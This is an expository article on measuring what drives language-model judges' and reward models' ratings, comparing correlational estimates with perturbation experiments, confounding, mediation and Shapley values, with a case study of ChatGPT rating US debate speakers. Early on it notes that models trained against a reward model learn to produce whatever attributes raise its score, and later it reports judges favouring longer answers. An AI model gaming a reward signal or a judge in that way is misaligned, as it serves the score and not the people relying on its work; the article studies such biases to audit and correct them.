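# Attribute perturbation and correlation as measures of what drives language model ratings

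## What it means for a rating to depend on an attribute

Attribute perturbation and correlation are two ways to find out which properties of a text drive the rating a language model gives it. People now use language models to grade essays, screen job applications, score speeches and compare other models' answers. A highly rated text may be accurate, long, polite and neatly formatted, so the rating alone does not show which of these properties mattered. With correlation, researchers check which properties go together with high ratings in existing texts. With perturbation, they change one property of a text, submit the altered version to the same model and record whether the rating changes. The two methods can give different results, even about whether a property raises or lowers the rating.

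An *attribute* is any describable property of an input that can take different values, such as its length, its tone or the speaker's political party. A *rating* is the score, choice or verdict that a model returns for an input.

### LLM judges and reward models

An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) prompted to grade or compare texts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats. The judge may score one response on a scale, such as 1 to 10, pick the better of two responses, or grade a response against a reference answer in the prompt. Judges don't require human annotators, so they are cheap to run on thousands of texts.

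A *reward model* is a model that developers train to score responses as a stand-in for human preference. The training data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one people preferred. Training usually follows the Bradley–Terry model, which *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) writes as

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

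where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers A, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Reward models are typically language models themselves: *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes one that consists of a 72-billion-parameter chat model with an added layer that outputs a single number. Such a number comes without reasons. Developers then train other models to earn high scores from it, so any attribute that raises the score is one that the trained models will learn to produce.

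### Estimates from unaltered inputs

Suppose a judge gives 1 point to every accurate answer and 0 to every inaccurate one, whatever the length. It rates 100 long answers, of which 80 are accurate, and 100 short answers, of which 20 are accurate.

| | Accurate (rating 1) | Inaccurate (rating 0) | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 80 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Short answers | 20 | 80 | 0.2 |

The simplest estimate of how much the rating depends on length is the *naive difference*, the mean rating of inputs that have the attribute minus the mean rating of inputs that lack it:

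$$\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} R(x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} R(x_i).$$

Here $R(x_i)$ is the rating of input $x_i$, $w_i$ is 1 if the input has the attribute and 0 otherwise, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of inputs with and without it. The naive difference for length is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, even though length has no effect on the judge's ratings.

A *correlation* coefficient, which measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together on a scale from −1 to 1, is no better. The correlation between length and rating here is also 0.6 (the two figures are equal because half the answers are long and half are accurate).

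Accuracy in this example is a *confounder*, meaning another property of the input that affects the rating and tends to occur together with the attribute under study. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives a messier example. If the negative responses in a dataset also tend to have typos and sloppy formatting, then comparing rewards for positive and negative responses measures the effect of typos and formatting along with that of sentiment. Collecting more responses of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

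Someone who has labelled the confounder can take it into account without altering any text. One way is to compare like with like. Among the 100 accurate answers, long and short ones all score 1; among the 100 inaccurate answers they all score 0; so the difference due to length is 0 in both groups. Regression does the same job with an equation,

$$R(x_i) \approx b_0 + b_1\,\text{long}_i + b_2\,\text{accurate}_i,$$

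in which each *regression weight* is the change in predicted rating that goes with a one-unit change in its attribute while the other attributes in the equation stay the same. With length alone in the equation, its weight is 0.6. Once accuracy joins it, the weight on length drops to 0 and accuracy takes a weight of 1.

In practice nobody has a perfect label for quality, so researchers use a substitute. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating how appropriately language learners phrase their requests, uses human scores. Longer requests tend to be more appropriate because the phrases that soften a request add words. In the tutorial's simulated data, length correlates 0.38 with human scores and 0.56 with LLM scores. Regressing the gap between the LLM score and the human score on length gives a weight of 0.23 points per standard deviation of length (9.5 words). This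 weight recovers the preference for length built into the simulation. With real raters, it would measure only how far the model's preference for length exceeds theirs, since people may like long requests too.

### Changing the attribute

A *perturbation*, or intervention, is a deliberate change to one attribute of an input, after which the model rates the input again. The target quantity is the *average causal effect*, also called the average treatment effect: the mean change in rating when the attribute changes and everything else about the input stays fixed. If $x^{(1)}$ and $x^{(0)}$ are versions of the same input with and without the attribute, then

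$$\text{average causal effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x^{(1)}) - R(x^{(0)})\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over inputs. The two versions are *counterfactual texts*: each shows what the other would have been if one attribute had differed. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, illustrate the idea with a restaurant review that praises the lobster and the decor and complains about a rude waiter. An editor turns the excellent lobster into a terrible one and leaves the decor and the waiter alone. Any change in a model's rating of the review is then the effect of the food.

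If we lengthen an answer without changing its accuracy, the score from the judge in the table stays the same. If we correct an inaccurate answer without changing its length, the score changes by 1. Both results are correct, and measuring the effect of length this way doesn't require accuracy labels across the dataset, only edits that leave accuracy unchanged.

Correlation can get the direction of an effect wrong, which is worse than finding an effect where there is none. A second judge might score accuracy as before but subtract 0.2 points for length. Long answers would then average 0.6 and short ones 0.2, so the naive difference would still favour long answers by 0.4, even though lengthening an answer would lower its rating by 0.2. The gap between the two figures depends on how strongly the confounder is associated with the attribute and how much it affects the rating.

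A *mediator*, unlike a confounder, is a property through which an attribute has part of its effect on the rating. For example, softening phrases make a request longer, so if a model rates longer requests higher, part of the phrases' effect comes through length. An editor who adds the phrases and trims words elsewhere to keep the length the same measures the effect of the phrases alone, while one who lets the request grow also measures the effect through length. Both are legitimate quantities, so anyone reporting a causal effect needs to make clear which one they mean.

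### Querying the same model again

Outside experiments, a dataset normally contains only one version of a text, such as the long answer or the short one, so the rating the other version would have received is unknown. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. It is hard to overcome with human raters, because a person who has read one version of an essay remembers it when reading the second.

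A language model can rate each item without access to its earlier ratings. Lippens (2023), in *Computer says 'no'*, sent ChatGPT 34,560 combinations of a job vacancy and a CV, each as a separate request through OpenAI's API, and asked how likely it would be to invite the candidate. The whole run took about eight hours. Because no request had access to the earlier ones, the CVs for a given vacancy could be identical except for the name. Researchers who send fictitious applications to human recruiters have to vary the CVs in other ways too, so that the recruiters don't notice, and this makes the results less precise. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses 24,024 pairs of profiles that differ only in whether the name is typical of Black or of White applicants.

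The two versions need to be rated in separate requests. If both are in one conversation, the model can see the first when it rates the second, and it loses its advantage over a human rater.

Re-querying is also only a partial solution, because the rater has no memory of the first version of the text, but someone still has to produce the second. Swapping a name is easy, but it is hard to make an answer more helpful while changing nothing else. If the edit also alters tone or grammar, this *off-target change* reintroduces a confounder.

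### Temperature and repeated queries

The same model can return different ratings for the same input. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a score $z_k$ for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The *temperature* $T$ controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At high temperatures, unlikely tokens are chosen more often; as $T$ approaches 0, the model picks the most probable token nearly every time. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) includes a small check of how temperature affects a judge's scores. Five runs on each of 30 items gave an average standard deviation of 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.

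Running a perturbation test at temperature 0 does not remove all the variation between repeated runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 and found that between 0.13% and about 10% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the benchmark. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, attributes most such variation to server load. Servers process simultaneous requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. The resulting small differences are sometimes enough to change which token is most likely.

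The second drawback is that temperature 0 can hide or inflate an effect. Suppose a judge puts 60% probability on a score of 7 and 40% on 8, for an expected score of 7.4. If an edit shifts those probabilities to 52% and 48%, the expected score rises by 0.08, but the judge still returns 7 at temperature 0. If the edit instead shifts them to 45% and 55%, the expected score rises by 0.15, but the score at temperature 0 rises by a full point.

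The alternative is to sample at a higher temperature and average. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) treats the mean of $k$ scores for the same response as an estimate of the expected score, and the noise in that mean shrinks with the square root of $k$. A claim about a particular text or a close comparison needs more repeats than a claim about an average. With a standard deviation of 1 per score, the difference between two single ratings has a standard deviation of about 1.4, enough to hide most effects on one text. Averaged over 200 pairs of texts, that noise falls to 0.1 even with one query per version. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two judges to choose between closely matched answers 50 times per question, and found that a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability.

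### Why the answer matters

Bias audits are the clearest case. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit when employers use automated tools to recommend candidates. The auditor must publish an impact ratio, a correlation-based estimate that divides the rate at which the tool selects members of one group by the rate for the most favoured group. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, computed such ratios from GPT-3.5's ratings of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas. The estimates were imprecise, and which racial groups they favoured depended on the cut-off score. The ratios also could not show whether a gap came from the model or from differences in the applicants' qualifications. So they made eight versions of each application, changing names, pronouns and other signs of race and gender, and had eight models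 rate them. The models generally rated women above men and minority candidates above White ones, by moderate amounts.

Auditors still need the first kind of figure. A tool that deletes every name before rating will pass a name-swap test perfectly, as Gaebler and colleagues point out, and may still rate a group lower because of other details in the application. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, argue for measuring whether similarly qualified members of different groups fare differently, whether or not the decision used group membership. A zero causal effect of the name does not rule out such a difference.

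People who rely on LLM judges worry that a leaderboard rewards something other than quality. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found that the longer of two news summaries won 74% of decided comparisons. When they held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the share fell to 57%. Rewriting to a word limit also changes content, so the drop is not purely an effect of length, but it suggests that much of the original advantage depended on the difference in length. Judges also differ in how they respond to length. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, padded answers to nearly three times their length in such a way that the padded and short versions should have tied. Llama 3.3-70B chose the padded version 44 percentage points more often than the short one, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 chose the short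 one 12 points more often.

The choice of method matters most when someone tries to fix the model. The developer of the earlier judge, which scores only accuracy, might mistake the naive difference of 0.6 for a length bias and subtract 0.6 from the score of every long answer. Long and short answers would then both average 0.2, and the naive difference would disappear. But the correction would have introduced a large length bias into a judge that had none. An accurate long answer would score 0.4 while an accurate short one scored 1, and lengthening any answer past the threshold would lower its score by 0.6.

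## When correlations match causal effects and when they do not

In the earlier example, a judge that scored only accuracy still rated long answers 0.6 points above short ones, because long answers were more often accurate. A formula gives the size of this error and implies most of the conditions under which correlation and perturbation agree.

### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose a rating is a weighted sum of two attributes plus noise,

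$$R = aW + bZ + \varepsilon,$$

where $W$ is the attribute under study, $Z$ is another attribute and the noise $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to both. Raising $W$ by one unit while leaving $Z$ alone changes the rating by $a$, so $a$ is the causal effect that a clean perturbation would measure. Someone without labels for $Z$ can only regress $R$ on $W$. The slope of that regression is the covariance of $R$ and $W$ divided by the variance of $W$. Substituting the expression for $R$ gives

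$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,W)}{\mathrm{Var}(W)} = \frac{a\,\mathrm{Var}(W) + b\,\mathrm{Cov}(W,Z) + \mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon,W)}{\mathrm{Var}(W)} = a + b\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W,Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(W)},$$

because the covariance of the noise with $W$ is zero. The last fraction is itself a slope: it is the average rise in $Z$ that goes with a one-unit rise in $W$. The error is therefore the effect of the omitted attribute multiplied by how strongly that attribute accompanies $W$. When $W$ is binary, the slope becomes a difference in means:

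$$\text{naive difference} = a + b\left(\bar{Z}_{W=1} - \bar{Z}_{W=0}\right).$$

For the judge that scores only accuracy, $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. Since 80% of long answers and 20% of short ones are accurate, the naive difference is 0 + 1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6.

Econometricians call the product term omitted-variable bias. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls the general result Cochran's formula and proves it using only algebra. In any dataset, the least-squares weight on $W$ when the equation omits $Z$ equals the weight when it includes $Z$ plus the product term. A causal assumption is needed only to interpret the weight from the longer equation as an effect.

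The error can also hide an effect. Suppose another judge rates the same 200 answers, adding 1 point for accuracy and subtracting 0.6 for length.

| | Accurate | Inaccurate | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 80 answers, rating 0.4 | 20 answers, rating −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Short answers | 20 answers, rating 1 | 80 answers, rating 0 | 0.2 |

The naive difference is −0.6 + 0.6 = 0, and the correlation between length and rating is also 0. Yet lengthening any one of these answers would lower its rating by 0.6 points. An auditor who used correlations to choose which attributes to perturb would never test length.

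Taking accuracy into account brings the effect back. The *partial correlation* of length and rating is the correlation that remains after a regression has removed whatever accuracy explains of each. It requires only the three ordinary correlations:

$$\rho_{RW\mid Z} = \frac{\rho_{RW} - \rho_{RZ}\,\rho_{WZ}}{\sqrt{1-\rho_{RZ}^2}\,\sqrt{1-\rho_{WZ}^2}}.$$

Here the correlation is 0 between length and rating, 0.8 between accuracy and rating, and 0.6 between length and accuracy. The partial correlation between length and rating, controlling for accuracy, is −0.48 / (0.6 × 0.8) = −1, so among equally accurate answers, length alone determines the rating.

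### Conditions for agreement

The error disappears if $W$ is unrelated to every other attribute that affects the rating. If half of the long answers and half of the short ones were accurate, the judge in the table would give long answers −0.1 on average and short ones 0.5. The naive difference would be −0.6, which is the true effect. Real-world texts are rarely this balanced, but researchers who write their own inputs can assign the attributes at random.

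Strictly, a linear regression only needs the attributes to be uncorrelated. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) gives a case in which a hidden variable completely determines the attribute under study but causes no bias. The same could happen with a judge that gives higher ratings to formal writing, if the texts are long when they are either very formal or very casual. Formality determines length, but long texts are no more formal on average than short ones, so the slope on length is correct.

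When attributes are correlated, the analyst has to measure the other relevant ones and adjust for them, and moderately good labels may not be enough. In the earlier example of a judge that scores only accuracy, suppose the accuracy labels are wrong for a random 10% of answers. A regression on length and labelled accuracy then gives length a weight of 0.28, although its true effect is 0. The labels capture only part of the difference in accuracy, and the regression attributes some of the rest to length because the two are correlated.

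The equation must also have the right form. Suppose a judge adds 1 point to an essay for containing a citation and takes 1 point off an email for containing one. Of 100 essays, 50 have a citation; of 100 emails, 10 do. The average effect of a citation over the 200 texts is 0, but a regression on citation and text type gives citations a weight of 0.47. This is because least squares gives more influence to groups in which the attribute varies more, in proportion to $np(1-p)$, where $n$ is the size of the group and $p$ the share of its texts with a citation. This quantity is 25 for essays and 9 for emails, so the weight is (25 − 9)/34 = 0.47. Allowing the effect to differ by text type solves the problem, but the analyst has to think of doing so.

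Nobody can be sure of having labelled everything relevant, but it is possible to ask how strong a missing attribute would have to be. For a regression on the attribute and whatever else the analyst has labelled, Chernozhukov and colleagues show that

$$|\text{error}| \le S\,\sqrt{R_Y^2\,\frac{R_D^2}{1-R_D^2}}.$$

$R_Y^2$ is the share of the unexplained variation in ratings that the missing attribute accounts for, and $R_D^2$ is its share of the unexplained variation in the attribute under study. $S$ is the ratio of the two unexplained standard deviations, which the analyst can compute. For the accuracy-only judge and a regression on length alone, $S$ is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A missing attribute with a 10% share of each could account for at most 0.08 of the 0.6-point difference. Accuracy explains all the remaining variation in ratings and 36% of the variation in length, so its bound is the full 0.6.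 The calculation shows how implausible a confounder would have to be to overturn a result, but it can't show that one exists.

Adjustment also requires *overlap*, meaning that at every level of the other attributes, some answers have the attribute and some lack it. If every long answer were accurate and every short one inaccurate, the data would fit a judge that rewards only accuracy, one that rewards only length, and one that gives half a point for each. A perturbation can produce a long, inaccurate answer, which would help distinguish these judges in a way that more data of the same kind would not.

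Even with perfect data, the two methods may estimate different quantities. In the citation example, the effect of a citation averages 0.67 over the 60 texts that have one and −0.29 over the 140 that don't. An experiment that deletes citations would therefore find a positive effect and one that adds them would find a negative effect, and both estimates would be correct. Reber and colleagues call these two averages the treatment effects on the treated and on the untreated, and point out that neither has to match the average over all texts.

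The naive difference may even be what someone wants to know. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) distinguishes the *isolated effect* of an attribute from its *natural effect*, which includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. A publisher who wants to know how readers react to existing humorous scripts, which also tend to be optimistic, needs the natural effect.

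Even without confounding, ranking attributes by correlation can give a different order from ranking them by effect. An effect is measured in rating points, while a correlation coefficient has no units and depends on both the effect and how common the attribute is. Suppose an attribute adds 1 point to a rating whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. Its correlation with the rating is 0.45 if half the texts have it, but 0.10 if 1% do.

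The attribute labels must also be produced separately from the rating. If a judge scores clarity and overall quality in one response, its general impression of the text may influence both scores, which psychologists call a halo effect. Suppose clarity and quality are unrelated, but each score is the true value plus a shared impression that varies as much as the true values do. The scores would then correlate at 0.5. Adjusting for other attributes of the text would not remove this correlation, because it arises in the scoring. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore has its judges score one criterion at a time in its main runs.

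*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measures halo effects as the correlation that remains between a rater's scores for different traits of an essay after a statistical model has accounted for the essay's general quality. On one set of essays, the median for LLM judges was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On another set, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. The LLM judges showed smaller halo effects than the human raters, but an attribute label from the same model that supplies the rating is still suspect.

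The conditions above apply to correlation. Perturbation also requires that edits make no off-target changes. If an edit to $W$ also shifts $Z$ by an average of $\delta$, the mean change in rating is $a + b\delta$, which has the same form as the omitted-variable formula. For example, suppose a rewriting model lengthens a set of inaccurate answers and also corrects 30% of them. The earlier judge, which gives 1 point for accuracy and subtracts 0.2 for length, would then rate them 0.1 higher on average, and length would appear to raise ratings. Reber and colleagues have a method for cancelling some of these errors. Even an edit with no such side effects changes the wording as well as the attribute, and *Compared to What?* (2026) warns against assuming that the choice of wording makes no difference.

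### Adjusting for the whole text

When people rate texts, a confounder can lie outside the text. For example, a famous author may write longer essays and also get higher marks for being famous. A language model's only input is its prompt, so apart from random variation between runs, any difference between its ratings of two texts must come from the prompts. So every confounder among the inputs is somewhere in the text, even if nobody has labelled it.

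It seems to follow that the analyst should forget about lists of labels and adjust for the entire text. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, explain why this fails. Their example is the effect of politeness on how quickly an email gets a reply. Overlap requires

$$0 < P(W=1 \mid \text{whatever the analyst adjusts for}) < 1,$$

but the words of an email determine whether it is polite, so given the whole text this probability is always 0 or 1. Comparing like with like would require a polite email and a rude email with exactly the same words.

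Gui and Veitch keep the information in the text that matters for confounding and discard the part that only reveals the attribute. They train a small language model to make two predictions for each text: the outcome if the text has the attribute and the outcome if it lacks it. These two numbers replace the text. A polite email and a rude one can share the same pair of predictions, so overlap becomes possible again. A second model estimates the probability of politeness from the two numbers, and a standard formula combines this probability with the predicted outcomes to estimate the effect. When Gui and Veitch skipped this second stage and used only the predicted outcomes, the estimates were substantially biased and their confidence intervals almost never contained the true value. No summary of the text can create overlap if rude emails never resemble polite ones in the respects that matter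 for confounding.

Lin and colleagues studied the trade-off more generally. A short summary of a text, such as which of a few dozen word categories it contains, preserves overlap but may omit a confounder. A longer summary, such as the hundreds of numbers in a language model's embedding, omits less but can nearly reveal the attribute. They tested this on Amazon reviews, using artificial counts of "helpful" votes so they knew the true effects. As they adjusted for more word categories, from two to nine, the estimates moved closer to the true effects and overlap became slightly worse.

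The results were less conclusive on real data. Lin and colleagues used Reddit posts to compare two weight-loss drugs and checked the estimates against a clinical trial. Every estimate's confidence interval included both the trial's result and zero. But compressing two of the embeddings to 200 numbers moved their estimates from outside the trial's confidence interval to inside it, so a more detailed embedding is not always better.

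Someone studying a model's ratings can avoid the problem by writing a rude version of the polite email and having the model rate it.

### Total and direct effects

Suppose a judge scores political speeches, each with the speaker's party named at the top. Speakers from party A take a conciliatory tone in 80% of their speeches, and speakers from party B do so in 30%. The judge gives 0.4 points for that tone, 0.3 for the policies that party A's speakers defend, and 0.1 for party A's name. If the speakers are otherwise alike, three reasonable comparisons give different answers about how much party affects the score.

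| Comparison | Party A minus party B |
|---|---|
| All speeches by each party's speakers | 0.6 |
| Speeches with the same tone | 0.4 |
| The same speech with the party name swapped | 0.1 |

The 0.6 is the *total effect* of the speaker's party on the rating, through every route. Tone is a mediator here, so adjusting for it removes the 0.2 points (0.5 × 0.4) that party contributes through tone. Swapping the name leaves tone and policies unchanged and measures only the effect of the label. A label swap that finds 0.1 is therefore consistent with a correlational study that finds 0.6, and the smaller number is not a correction of the larger one for someone who wants to know whether the judge favours party A's speeches.

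The omitted-variable formula is the same for a mediator and a confounder. Leaving out tone changes the estimate by 0.2, as would leaving out a confounder with the same associations. That 0.2 is part of the effect if party influences tone and an error if it doesn't, and the correlations among party, tone and rating are not enough to determine which is the case.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) sets out the computer scientist Judea Pearl's general definitions of these effects. The *controlled direct effect* is the change in the outcome when the cause changes and the mediator stays at a chosen value. For the *natural direct effect*, the mediator instead stays at the value it would have had before the change. The *natural indirect effect* is the change in the outcome when the cause stays the same and the mediator moves to the value it would have had if the cause had changed.

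In the example with the speeches, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but they need not. Suppose a judge gives 1 point only to speeches that are both labelled party A and conciliatory, and that party A's speakers are always conciliatory and party B's never are. Starting from party B, changing only the label or only the tone leaves the score at 0. The natural direct and indirect effects are therefore both 0, but the total effect is 1. An auditor who perturbed one attribute at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

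Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, isolated a direct effect in arithmetic word problems, where the mediator is the correct answer. Changing the numbers normally changes the correct answer, and a good model should respond to that. So they also changed the numbers without changing the correct answer, for example from 12 + 13 to 10 + 15. Any change in the model's answer is then an unwanted direct effect of the numbers. Among the GPT models without instruction tuning, larger ones tended to respond more to changes in the correct answer, but they were not necessarily more robust to changes that preserved it. Measuring only the total effect would not have separated these two responses.

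A label can also affect what a model infers about details the prompt leaves out. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o mini to play a shopper and varied only the price in the prompt, for 40 products. When the stated price was higher, the model filled in higher prices for the shopper's previous purchase and for a competing product. Simulated demand first rose with price and then fell, whereas about 1,000 people who answered a similar survey bought less as prices rose. Gui and Toubia attribute this to an ambiguity in the prompt, which could describe a price that someone has *set to* a given level or one that *happens to be* at that level. In the second case, a high price is evidence of an expensive shop. Telling the model that the price was random brought its predictions closer to the human answers for every model they tried, by 1% to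 more than 60%.

A judge rating a speech might infer from the label "party A" that the speaker is probably experienced, and raise the score. The label then caused the increase, and the swap measures it correctly. The inference is a problem only if we want to know how the judge would respond to party with its assumptions about experience unchanged, which the swap doesn't show. Stating the speaker's experience in the prompt might hold those assumptions fixed, but mentioning an attribute can also make it matter more. When Gui and Toubia stated the competitor's price, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than the competitor, which is not how people shop.

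### Conditional and interventional Shapley values

The same disagreement appears in a widely used method for explaining individual predictions. A *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, divides a total among the players who produced it. Here the players are the features of an input, and the total is the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output. Let $v(T)$ be the expected output when only the features in the set $T$ have known values. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which $v$ changes when that feature joins the known ones, over all orders in which the features could join. With two features,

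$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big],$$

and $\phi_2$ is the same with the features exchanged.

The definition does not specify how to handle the unknown features. The *conditional* version averages over inputs that share the known values, so knowing one feature gives information about the others. The *interventional* version fixes the known values and draws the rest from their overall distribution, as if someone had set the known features by hand.

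Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that ignores one of its two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Both features are 0 or 1, they are always equal, and each value is equally likely. We might think of $x_1$ as accuracy and $x_2$ as length in a dataset where all long answers are accurate and all short ones are not. For the input (1, 1):

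| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| $v(\varnothing)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $v(\{1\})$ | 1 | 1 |
| $v(\{2\})$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $v(\{1,2\})$ | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to $x_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Credit to $x_2$ | 0.25 | 0 |

The conditional and interventional approaches differ in the value they give $v(\{2\})$. The conditional expectation rises to 1 because learning that an answer is long tells us it is accurate, while the interventional expectation stays at 0.5 because setting the length to "long" tells us nothing about accuracy.

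Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is correct because a program's inputs cause its output, however the features are causally related in the world, and explaining the output means asking what would happen if those inputs changed. They were also worried about SHAP, a popular software package whose theory used the conditional version but whose code used the interventional one as an approximation. Other researchers were trying to improve the approximation, and Janzing and colleagues thought they were making it worse.

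The main objection to the interventional version is that it depends on the model's output for inputs that never occur, such as a long inaccurate answer in the dataset just described. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management because relying on such inputs can give strongly correlated features implausibly large credit.

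*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, so the explanation should be true to the bank's model. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced the top features with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking, because the conditional ranking credited features that the model barely used.

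A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response uses the model only as a tool for studying the disease. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of gene activity to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. This time the conditional ranking recovered more of those 40 genes. The model tended to use one gene from a correlated group, and the conditional values spread the credit to the others.

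In another of their tests, the conditional version gave credit to body mass index in a mortality model that did not use it, because body mass index correlates with waist circumference and other features the model did use. Janzing and colleagues would count this as a mistake. Chen and colleagues think it could help reveal that a model uses stand-ins for a sensitive attribute, although they concede that an ordinary correlation analysis could do that too.

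By Chen and colleagues' criterion, finding out what drives a model's ratings requires the interventional version, and therefore perturbation. The objection about impossible inputs still has some force. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) identifies serious difficulties with both versions, because the conditional one needs an additional model of how the features are related and the interventional one relies on the model's behaviour outside its usual range. For example, an auditor who puts party B's name on a speech defending party A's best-known policy creates a text that the judge may never otherwise encounter. If the score drops, the label caused the drop, but the judge may have been reacting to the mismatch between the label and the speech, and the same label might not lower the score of an ordinary party B speech.

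## Debate ratings: a correlation network checked by changing stated values

In *Exploring the Jungle of Bias*, Jenny, Billeter and colleagues (2023) applied both methods to one set of ratings. ChatGPT had given Democrats higher marks than Republicans for their arguments in US presidential debates, and the researchers wanted to know whether party itself was the reason. They used correlations to build a network of the attributes that seemed to shape the marks. Then they checked some of its links by perturbation, stating a slightly higher or lower value for an attribute in the prompt and asking the model for the mark again. The two sets of estimates looked similar, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because of problems with both the network and the perturbation.

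### How the model rated the debates

The transcripts cover 47 presidential and vice-presidential debates going back to 1960. Jenny and colleagues cut them into 419 overlapping slices of about 1,900 words, so that the model would see some context without too many changes of topic. They then drew 150 slices at random. All the ratings came from gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, the June 2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT, at temperature 0.

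Jenny and colleagues defined 103 attributes of a speaker, such as clarity, respectfulness, use of evidence and how much the speaker's proposals would help the poor. Each query contained a whole slice, named one speaker and asked for one attribute as a number from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant an average person in an average situation. For example, the model gave Ross Perot 0.2 for academic tone. They also tried asking about several speakers at once, but based the analysis on separate queries because those were more reliable. They then added facts from outside the model to the ratings, including the year of the debate, the speaker's party and whether that party won the election.

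The whole run took 81,621 queries and cost $321. Jenny and colleagues estimate that human annotators at $20 an hour would have cost about $328,000, which is why it is appealing to have the model label the attributes as well as give the ratings.

The outcome variable is the *score*, the average of the model's answers to four questions about the speaker's arguments. Speakers' names appeared in both the transcript and the question, so the model's ratings could depend on what it had learnt in training about Barack Obama or Mitt Romney, as well as on what they said.

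### The Standard Fairness Model

Jenny and colleagues frame their question with the *Standard Fairness Model*, a template for causal diagrams from research on discrimination. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) defines the model with four groups of variables.

| Group | Role | Possible example from the debates |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ | Protected attribute | The speaker's party |
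| $Y$ | Outcome | The model's score |
| $W$ | Mediators, which $X$ may influence | The speaker's tone |
| $Z$ | Confounders, which $X$ does not influence | The year of the debate |

A gap in outcomes can arise in three ways. The protected attribute may affect the outcome directly ($X \to Y$), it may act through the mediators ($X \to W \to Y$), or the confounders may link the attribute and the outcome even though neither affects the other ($X \leftarrow Z \to Y$). The first two together make up the total effect from the previous section.

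The template is convenient because the analyst only has to sort the variables into groups and can ignore how the mediators affect one another, but the analyst must assume that no hidden variable links the groups. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) uses the same template and explains that adjusting for $Z$ blocks the third route, leaving only the causal effect.

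Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate the routes with university admissions. In their example, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants, while the other departments admit 10%. Men's overall admission rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59% and women's is 45%. The gap of 14 percentage points matches the one they report for real data from Berkeley. Because no department treats men and women differently, the whole gap comes through the choice of department rather than the admissions decision. This breakdown does not determine whether the university should address the difference in applications.

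Nobody has a full list of the mediators and confounders for a language model, because they may lie in the prompt or in what the model learnt during training. Jenny and colleagues took their candidates from research on the quality of arguments. They did not sort these into mediators and confounders or estimate the size of the effect through each route, so the template describes the question they asked, but they relied on the correlation network to answer it.

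### From correlations to a dependency network

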